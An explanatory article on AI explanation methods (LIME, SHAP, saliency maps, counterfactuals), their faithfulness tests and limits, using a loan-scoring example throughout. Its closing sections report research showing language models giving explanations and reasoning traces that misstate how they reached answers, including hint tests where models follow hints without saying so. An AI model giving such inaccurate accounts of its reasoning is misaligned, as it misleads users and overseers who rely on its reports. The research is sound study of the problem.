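# Explanations, model cards and data provenance statements: what they tell the users of AI systems

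## Three kinds of information for users, and how their effects are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score loan applications, read medical scans and draft text. Most of them use a model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a large set of past examples (the training data) and applies them to new cases. Because nobody writes these patterns down as rules, even the developer often cannot say in plain words why a model gave a certain output. Developers, researchers and lawmakers have tried to make up for this with explanations of what a system does, documents about the model, and statements about where the training data came from. They commonly expect this information to make users feel more confident in the system. Whether it does, and whether the system deserves that confidence, must be measured separately.

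A user here is anyone who acts on an AI system's output or is subject to it. Developers, auditors and regulators may read the same material, but for other purposes and usually with more expertise.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI system gives a low score to an application for a €10,000 loan, and the bank turns the applicant down. The system's users here are the applicant, who is affected by the decision, and the loan officer, who could have followed the score or overruled it.

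The applicant will probably ask why. An explanation is information about why a system gave an output, or about how it works in general. Here it might be that existing debts lowered the score most, or that the bank would have approved €7,000. In some places the law requires an explanation. EU member states have had to apply a new consumer credit directive since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ CCD II*, 2023). It entitles consumers to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated credit assessment (text hosted by Lawplayer). The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, quotes a requirement that a lender's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In May 2025 it withdrew its guidance on how this applies to complex algorithms (NCLC, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*, 2022), but that did not change the underlying rule.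 The European phrase requires clarity and the American one accuracy, and an explanation can easily have one without the other.

A model card is a structured document that describes a model's intended uses, test results, training data and limits. The card for the scoring model might state that the developer built the model for small personal loans and that it makes more mistakes with young borrowers. Readers can use the card to judge whether the model is fit for this sort of decision, but it does not cover the applicant's own refusal. Companies also publish system cards, which are longer documents on a deployed AI system, including its safety tests and safeguards.

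A data provenance statement describes where training data came from, how and when it was collected and processed, and under what rights. In the loan case, the data might be ten years of the bank's own repayment records. A careful reader could infer that the model was trained on few examples of people who have never borrowed, and could ask whether past customers agreed to this use of their records. The reader still would not know why this particular application failed.

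All three were first aimed mainly at technical users, not at the refused applicant. Machine-learning researchers proposed model cards and standard dataset descriptions in the late 2010s, chiefly so that other developers could judge whether a model or dataset suited their purpose. Explanations began as a tool for programmers. Decades later, *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) still found that research on explainable AI concentrated on technical users who debug and improve models, and largely ignored the drivers, doctors and bankers who have to work with the results.

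Labels that mark a picture, video or text as AI-made differ from these three kinds of information because they concern the origin of a piece of content. An applicant who learns from such a label that AI drafted the refusal letter knows nothing more about the refusal.

### Terms for explanations

A local explanation covers a single output, such as this refusal, while a global explanation covers how the model works overall, such as the weight it generally gives to income. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, also separates explanations by how they are produced. Some models are simple enough to read directly. If a score is a weighted sum of income, debt and years in work, the weights are a built-in explanation. For more complex models, developers use a separate step to produce a post-hoc explanation after the model has given its output.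 One such step is to vary the inputs and record how the output changes.

The form of an explanation also matters to the user. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. SHAP and LIME are widely used methods for this. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, like the smaller loan above. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases.

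Because a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step, it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. A faithful explanation can still leave out nearly everything. A high-level explanation is a short, general account without the details of the case or the mechanism, such as "The system compares your income, debts and payment history with those of earlier borrowers." A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but carries no information, such as "We refused your application because our assessment did not support approval."

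### Where the link to confidence came from

The idea that explanations make users more confident is older than today's machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a 1984 chapter by MYCIN's makers, describes how one of them, Edward Shortliffe, added a command that displayed the rule in use, in programming code, to help find errors. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician.

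This led to two commands, WHY and HOW. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program shows the rule behind the question: given what it has already established about the organism, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) for a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the larger goal that the rule serves. HOW shows the evidence for any single premise, which in one case is a fact the physician had typed in earlier.

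MYCIN's explanations were local and built-in, and there was little doubt that they were faithful, because the program displayed the rules it was applying. They were still partial, because the program contained no information about why a rule was medically sound. Its developers came to see this as a serious gap, especially for teaching.

The 1984 chapter lists acceptance and persuasion among the reasons for wanting explanations. It argues that users who find a system's reasoning sensible on several test cases will be more likely to trust its conclusions on new ones. The papers of Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, include a 1981 document titled *How does MYCIN create confidence in the user?*

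The evidence at the time was physicians' opinions. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in computing, since 85 of them had signed up for a course on medical computing, and nobody tested whether an explanation changed a decision. Still, the two ratings are consistent if physicians expected to use the explanations to catch the program's mistakes rather than to be persuaded by them.

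The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) applied the idea to machine learning in May 2017, when it began a four-year programme on explainable AI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give its aim as helping end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" is important because it allows for justified doubt. The intended users were intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles, whom DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page calls "warfighters".

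The programme planned to measure whether users liked an explanation, whether they understood the system better, whether they performed the task better, and whether their trust was appropriate. The test conditions included the same system with full, partial and no explanations, and a conventional system without explanations as a further baseline. By 2021 the studies had involved about 12,700 participants. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from DARPA, Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder users.

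### Trust, decision confidence and reliance

Preference, trust and performance can thus vary independently, so research on explanations needs a separate word for each. Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the system is dependable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies, of which 60 used surveys and questionnaires and 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

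Decision confidence is how sure a user is of a decision made with the system's help. It can differ from trust in the system. For example, a loan officer who doubts the scoring model may overrule it after calling the applicant's employer, and feel certain of the decision.

Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, while calibrated reliance means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. These terms suit the loan officer better than the applicant, who cannot overrule the system. For the applicant, the comparable test is whether an explanation helps them spot and contest a mistaken refusal or only makes the refusal easier to accept.

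In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whoever receives it. Trust benefits the giver only when the two match. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, O'Neill says, "Trustworthiness is more important than trust." The lecture cites a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents said they trusted doctors to tell the truth, but this figure doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor. Similarly, a questionnaire on trust in an AI system doesn't help users decide whether to trust it.

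### A worked example

Take a yes/no task with 100 cases, in which the AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Since there are only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer automatically arrives at the right one. If the user accepts *a* of the 80 right answers and *b* of the 20 wrong ones, the number of correct decisions is

*a* + (20 − *b*).

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user accepts 75 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 75 + 10 = 85 correct decisions, five more than the AI would score alone. The developer then adds a persuasive explanation, and the user's trust rises. The user now accepts 79 of the right answers but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones, so correct decisions fall to 79 + 2 = 81.

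| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Answers followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI every time | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| First user, no explanation | 75 | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| First user, persuasive explanation | 79 | 18 | 97 | 81 |
| Sceptical user, no explanation | 50 | 5 | 55 | 65 |
| Sceptical user, persuasive explanation | 74 | 17 | 91 | 77 |
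| First user, explanation that exposes errors | 79 | 4 | 83 | 95 |

The first user originally rejected 15 answers, 5 right and 10 wrong. After seeing the persuasive explanation, the user accepted 4 of the 5 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, which is four fifths of each group. The explanation made right and wrong answers equally more convincing, so it did not help the user tell them apart.

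Persuasion of this sort moves a user's score towards the AI's own score of 80, whether the user starts above or below it. The sceptical user in the table rejects many right answers and gets only 65 decisions correct. If an explanation persuades this user to accept four fifths of the answers they would have rejected, the total rises to 77. An experiment with sceptical participants could therefore find that an explanation improved decisions, even though it didn't help anyone judge individual cases.

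An explanation that exposes errors produces a different pattern. In the last row, the user makes 95 correct decisions while following slightly fewer of the AI's answers than before. A study that measured only how often people agreed with the AI would count this as a small failure.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal analysis and technical tests can establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but they usually involve no users and so don't show how people interpret it. Audits of published documents establish what companies disclose, but an auditor who has only the document generally cannot check whether it is true, and a complete model card may never reach a loan applicant. Controlled experiments give the best evidence of cause, provided the comparison group gets the same AI without the explanation. If that group has no AI at all, the measured effect includes the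 AI's help as well as the explanation's, and Haag separates the two comparisons. Many experiments also take place online, away from real work. By Turek's count, 10,800 of DARPA's 12,700 participants took part unsupervised. Interviews and observation can reach doctors and loan officers on the job, but they rarely isolate the effect of an explanation from other influences there. Pooled studies give a steadier average than any single experiment, but they are limited by what the experiments measured. For example, Atf and Lewis calculate a correlation between explainability and trust, which cannot show whether users trusted the right outputs.

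## How explanation methods work and what they leave out

Post-hoc explanation methods differ mainly in which changes to the input they try and how they summarize the results for the user. A toy model with only four possible scores is enough to check what each method keeps and drops.

Suppose the bank's scoring model uses only two inputs, income and existing debt, and the bank approves loans that score 62 or more.

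| Applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 40 |
| High income, high debt | 60 |
| Low income, low debt | 50 |
| High income, low debt | 80 |

In this model, a high income adds 20 points for applicants with high debt and 30 points for applicants with low debt. Any method that gives income a single number therefore leaves out how its effect depends on debt.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME does not look inside the model. It fits a much simpler model to the real one's behaviour around a single case:

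1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing, and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

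LIME fits a simple model *g* by minimising *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). *L* is the squared error between *g* and the real model *f*, π gives more weight to copies closer to the original input, and Ω penalises complexity in *g*.

The applicant with high income and low debt scores 80. For this applicant, a "missing" part means low income or high debt, so there are four cases to try. If the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the two cases with one change ½ each, and the case with both changes ¼, the best-fitting weighted sum gives income 26.7 points and debt 16.7. If distant cases count for much less, the figures approach 30 and 20, which is what the applicant would lose from each change on its own. If all four cases count equally, the figures are 25 and 15. Nothing in the model determines the right weighting, so whoever sets up LIME has to choose it.

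The user sees a short list of features with their weights. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The list shows which parts of this input pushed the output up or down, but it applies only to cases close to this one.

Such a list can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This explanation gives users good reason to trust the classifier less.

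LIME can also fail, as its inventors acknowledge. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can express that. If the model's output bends sharply even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the sum fits and showing users the estimate. Another problem is that the copies are random, so a second run can draw different ones. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

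### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins, across all the groups of colleagues who might already be there.

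For a model, the features take the place of the employees and the score takes the place of the profit. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the values of a baseline, a reference case chosen for comparison. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

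With two features there are only two orderings. Start from a baseline of low income and high debt, which scores 40, and move to the applicant who scores 80:

- Income first: income raises the score from 40 to 60 (+20), then debt raises it from 60 to 80 (+20).
- Debt first: debt raises the score from 40 to 50 (+10), then income raises it from 50 to 80 (+30).

Income's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 30, which is 25. Debt's value is the average of 20 and 10, which is 15. The two values add up to 40, which is the gap between the baseline and the applicant.

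Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that, among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values have three properties at once: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with the weights used above lacks the first property, because its simple model puts the applicant's score at 78.9, not 80.

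An exact calculation has to cover every combination of features, and with 30 features there are more than a billion. SHAP software therefore estimates the values. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs a regression like LIME's, with weights chosen to produce the Shapley values.

The user typically sees a bar for each feature, and together the bars show how the user's score comes to differ from the baseline. For example, a baseline of 40, plus 25 for income and 15 for debt, gives a final score of 80.

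### Saliency maps

For images, a common explanation is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels to which the model's output is most sensitive. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it from the gradient, the rate at which the score for a label such as "dog" changes as a pixel's value changes. They use the size of the gradient at each pixel, ignoring its sign, and for colour images they keep the largest value among the colour channels. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

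The bright areas over parts of the picture mark the pixels where a very slight change would alter the score most. Users may well read them as showing where the model looked, which is a broader claim. Because the method drops the sign, a bright pixel could raise the score or lower it. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tried using the maps to find objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had trained their network only on labels, not on the objects' positions. The bright areas tend to fall on the object, but far from reliably.

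A gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*). As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the curve flattens and the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034. A map made from that gradient would show almost nothing for the only feature in the model. Similarly, an income may be so high that another €1,000 makes no difference to the score, even though income is the main reason the score is high.

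Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a baseline to the input and multiplying by the distance. In Sarpong and Commey's example, it recovers the full 0.993. But the result, like a Shapley value, depends on the baseline.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have changed a decision about them. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. A company can produce them without disclosing how its model works.

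A program finds a counterfactual by searching for inputs that would produce the desired output and picking those that differ least from the real case. In the toy model, an applicant with high income and high debt scores 60, just short of the pass mark. The counterfactual is "With low debt, you would have scored 80 and we would have approved the loan." For an applicant with low income and high debt, neither a higher income nor lower debt is enough alone, so the explanation has to name both.

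A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different more directly than any list of weights. But it depends on a measure of distance, because someone has to decide whether paying off €3,000 of debt is a smaller change than earning €2,000 more a year. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure open and recommend offering several varied counterfactuals. A user who gets only one doesn't learn about the alternatives.

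The smallest change is also not always one that a person can make, as *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out. A counterfactual by definition holds all the other inputs constant, but *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that in real life a change in one input may cause a change in another. For example, an applicant who takes a new job to reach the £45,000 goes back to zero years with their current employer, and a model that counts those years might refuse them again. The bank may also have replaced the model by then. Experiments with users, covered later, test whether counterfactuals help people decide.

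### Similar past cases

Haag matches explanation types to the questions a user would ask, with attributions for "Why?", counterfactuals for "How to?" and examples for "What else?". A simple example-based method measures the distance between the applicant and each earlier case, then shows the nearest cases and their outcomes. The applicant might see three people with similar incomes and debts whom the bank also refused.

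The user has to work out what the cases have in common. The choice of cases again depends on a measure of distance, and if that measure gives little weight to a feature the model relies on heavily, the cases shown will resemble the applicant in the wrong respects. Similar cases also may not be the ones that shaped the output. Tracing an output to particular training data takes other techniques.

### Different models, same explanation

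Very different models can have the same Shapley values, even when a program calculates the values exactly. The table adds two more versions of the scoring model.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt (baseline) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| High income, high debt | 60 | 65 | 30 |
| Low income, low debt | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| High income, low debt | 80 | 80 | 80 |
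| Shapley value of income | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Shapley value of debt | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Model A is the one used so far. In Model B, high income adds 25 points and low debt adds 15, regardless of the other feature's value, so the Shapley values describe the model completely. All three models give the applicant with high income and low debt a score of 80 and would produce the same explanation for that score.

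Suppose this applicant has a friend with the same high income but high debt. The friend reads "income +25", adds 25 to the baseline of 40, and expects a score of 65, which is enough to pass. That is right under Model B, but under Model A the friend scores 60 and the bank refuses the loan. The gap is larger under Model C, which would be a strange way to score loans. There, a high income without low debt lowers the score from 40 to 30, even though income's Shapley value is still 25.

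With two features, the Shapley values depend only on the scores at the two ends (40 and 80) and on the difference between the two middle scores, which is 10 points in every column. The friend needs to know the middle scores, but these can rise or fall together without changing the explanation.

The explanation is correct in each case, because it accounts for one applicant's score relative to one baseline. A counterfactual explanation would distinguish Model B from Models A and C. An applicant with low income and high debt needs to change both features under Models A and C, but under Model B a higher income is enough. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) argues more generally that importance scores can mislead people about which changes would alter an outcome.

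### The choice of baseline

An attribution always depends on a comparison. Under Model A, the friend has high income and high debt, and is refused because a score of 60 is two points short. The explanation of this refusal depends on whom the bank compares the friend with.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 40 | +20 | 0 |
| Equal numbers of all four kinds of applicant | 57.5 | +11.25 | −8.75 |
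| High income, low debt | 80 | 0 | −20 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values for the same person and the same model. The top row contains no reason for the refusal, because the friend's debt matches the baseline and so its value is zero. The bottom row attributes the whole refusal to debt. To explain refusals, a bank would do better to compare people with applicants it had approved, but a standard software setting may well use a different baseline.

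An all-zeros baseline can be even more arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data file codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes men as 1, even though the person and the model's predictions are the same in both cases. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point. When *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) compared baselines on a German credit dataset, the results from all-zeros and average-value baselines usually conflicted with those from the other methods.

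SHAP usually averages over many past cases, as in the middle row, rather than using a single baseline. When features are correlated, the result also depends on how the program fills in a "missing" feature. It can draw values from everyone in the data, or only from people who match the applicant on the features already in place. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with two inputs that are either both 0 or both 1, and a model that uses only the first. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. Drawing from everyone credits the full ½ to the first input. Drawing only from matching cases credits ¼ to each input, even though the model doesn't use the second.

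The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features, and the matching-cases version still gave credit to all seven. They conclude that, with so many versions, the mathematical proof of uniqueness is "meaningless" for explaining models. A loan applicant could see "postcode" in an explanation of a model that doesn't use postcodes. Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to credit unused features, but Chen and colleagues find it useful because it can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic, such as sex, through other features correlated with it.

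### Causes in the computer and causes in the world

Janzing and colleagues distinguish between the numbers entered into a program and the real-world quantities they represent. The numbers cause the program's output, so an attribution such as "Income +25" can describe what happens when somebody types in a different income. Although it sounds like a statement about what a higher income does, it is not evidence of how income, debt and repayment affect one another outside the computer.

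SHAP's documentation includes a warning about this, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. In it, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they knew the true causes of every renewal. They trained a model to predict renewals and applied SHAP. Customers who reported more software bugs got higher predictions, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into one made it less likely. The customers who reported bugs were heavy users who needed the product. Because the sales staff gave the biggest discounts to the least interested customers, discounts got a negative attribution even though they slightly increased renewals.

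SHAP described the model correctly in both cases. The model had learned a correlation, which is enough for prediction. In the simulation, attributions matched real effects only for features, such as the state of the economy, that were unrelated to the other features and to any hidden cause. That is rarely a safe assumption in lending. If people with store cards default more often, a model may give everyone who has one a lower score, but closing the card would not make anyone more likely to repay a loan.

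### An impossibility theorem

A positive attribution for income doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. Suppose that a score depends on income alone and that the baseline is an income of €20,000, which scores 40. An applicant earning €50,000 scores 65, so income gets an attribution of +25. In one model, the score rises steadily with income. In another, it rises to 70 at €45,000 and then falls, passing 65 at €50,000. The attribution is the same in both models, but earning €1,000 more would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

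*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. For any two ways a model's output might respond to a small change in a feature, such as rising and falling, there are two sufficiently flexible models that respond in these ways and have the same attribution for the feature. A user who knows only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at how the model responds. The proof changes the model's behaviour only far from the applicant's case, which is enough to move the attribution to any desired value.

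The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The method is "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
- The method is "linear": if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
- The feature can vary more or less continuously around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
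- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off. Ordinary neural networks do. Linear models don't, and for them attributions give the right answer.

Loan models with two yes/no features are too simple for the theorem to cover, though Model C shows a similar gap.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, including contrived ones that no bank would train. Two results from Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the problem is not limited to contrived models. For a family of very simple curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong for more than a quarter of the models. They also trained neural networks on eight real datasets, including one on credit approval, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better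 on tabular data, though not on images. Gradients do have a guarantee for small enough changes.

Defenders of attribution methods mostly respond by narrowing what an attribution is for. A few months before the theorem appeared, Chen and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, argued that different versions of Shapley values serve different purposes, and that dividing credit among correlated features is a problem for ordinary linear regression too. Sarpong and Commey hold that dependence on the baseline is "the correct behaviour" as long as researchers state which baseline they used. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. But it describes the result as "not a criticism of SHAP", which calculates its values correctly for each model.

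*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes it as unsurprising that a simple sum cannot represent a highly non-linear model, and proposes attributions for groups of features instead. This understates the theorem, because its proof uses models made of a few straight pieces. Other researchers criticize SHAP more strongly. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that Shapley values are not a natural fit for what people want from explanations, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for reassessing the main conclusions that earlier studies drew with SHAP.

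Stating the baseline makes an attribution easier to interpret, but it does not make "income +25" a reliable sign that a raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing this directly by running the model again with the changed input. A bank could do this in moments for a single question about income, but a broader search takes many more runs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, provided its output cannot jump abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Applicants usually cannot run the bank's model, so they depend on the bank to run the test for them.

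## Technical tests of whether explanations match the model

When a model is too complex to read directly, neither a bank nor a researcher has a list of correct explanations to check the model's explanations against. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the model, the input or the explanation and checking whether the rest changes as it should.

### Saliency maps from scrambled models

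*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. A neural network stores what it learns in weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end to the input end, and redrew the map after each step. If a map stays the same when the weights are randomized, it cannot be showing anything the network learned.

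A second test used a new network, trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they contain no information about the relation between a picture and its correct label.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's last layers, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any model or training data. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, although the positive and negative values no longer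 matched the original. Someone looking at that map could easily assume that the network had recognised a bird.

Later work made the verdict on particular methods less certain by showing that the outcome of the scrambling test depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. Here Guided Backpropagation passed too, because its maps highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise and looked different from its maps for a random network.

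Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a newer image model, and found that its maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomized. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which the test can't establish on its own. A faithful map has to change when the model does, but a map that changed in a meaningless way would also pass.

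### Methods that disagree

Another approach is to explain the same output with several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared whether the methods agreed on which features came top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the score. They did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

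Researchers have defined measures of how closely two explanations of the same decision agree. Suppose SHAP lists a loan applicant's top three features, in order, as debt (lowers the score), income (raises it) and years in work (raises it), while LIME lists debt (lowers), income (lowers) and age (raises). The lists share two of three features, so "feature agreement" is ⅔. Both shared features are in the same positions, so "rank agreement" is also ⅔. "Signed rank agreement" also requires the same direction, which only debt has, so it is ⅓.

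Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets. The methods agreed less on German loan applications, which had 20 features, than on criminal records, which had seven. Agreement was lowest for text, where rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, agreement was higher on large patches than on single pixels. LIME and SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90, while the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

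Two explanation methods can disagree about the same person and both be right. On a dataset of criminal records, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and disagreed with Integrated Gradients, which makes sense because only Integrated Gradients compares the case with a baseline. But an applicant normally gets one list of factors and doesn't learn that another method would have produced a different one.

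People who choose an explanation method have little to guide them. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Practitioners would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* proved that there is also a limit to what better methods can achieve when features are strongly correlated. Sun's thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which evaluates explanations of language models, concludes that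 no single type of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task.

All these tests assume the developer is trying to be accurate, but a developer can make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

### Reasons that a language model generates

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, produces text piece by piece, calculating each time what should come next. If a user asks why it gave an answer, it produces the explanation in the same way, so the explanation need not match the calculation that led to the answer.

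*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced the calculation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it gave a good explanation of the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, but left out the lookup.

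Many current models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Because the model continues from this text, the trace can influence the answer, unlike a reason given afterwards, but it need not be a full record of how the model reached that answer. A language model carries out many calculations in parallel, and Barez and colleagues argue that a single line of text can follow at most one of them. In one of their examples, the model still answered 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from a trace about the square root of 144. In another, the trace gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct figure, 13, without mentioning a correction.

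It is also hard to tell from a trace which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen models solve mathematics problems, then restarted them 50 times from each step to see how often they reached the same final answer. In one trace, two steps began with text about a possible error. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. For the smallest model, fewer than 2% of steps had a clear effect.

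Du and colleagues then trained other AI models to find the important steps from the text alone. Of the steps these models were most confident about, 55–60% were important when the solution was wrong, but only 8–16% were when it was right. The experiment gives no reason to expect that human readers would do better, though they might.

Many researchers still treat traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217 had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

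### The hint test

The most common test of a reasoning trace has three steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, count how many traces mention the hint.

If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and 10 of the traces for those 40 answers mention it, the score is 25%. The test works because the researcher inserted the hint and so knows one real cause of the answer. It does not show whether the rest of the trace is accurate.

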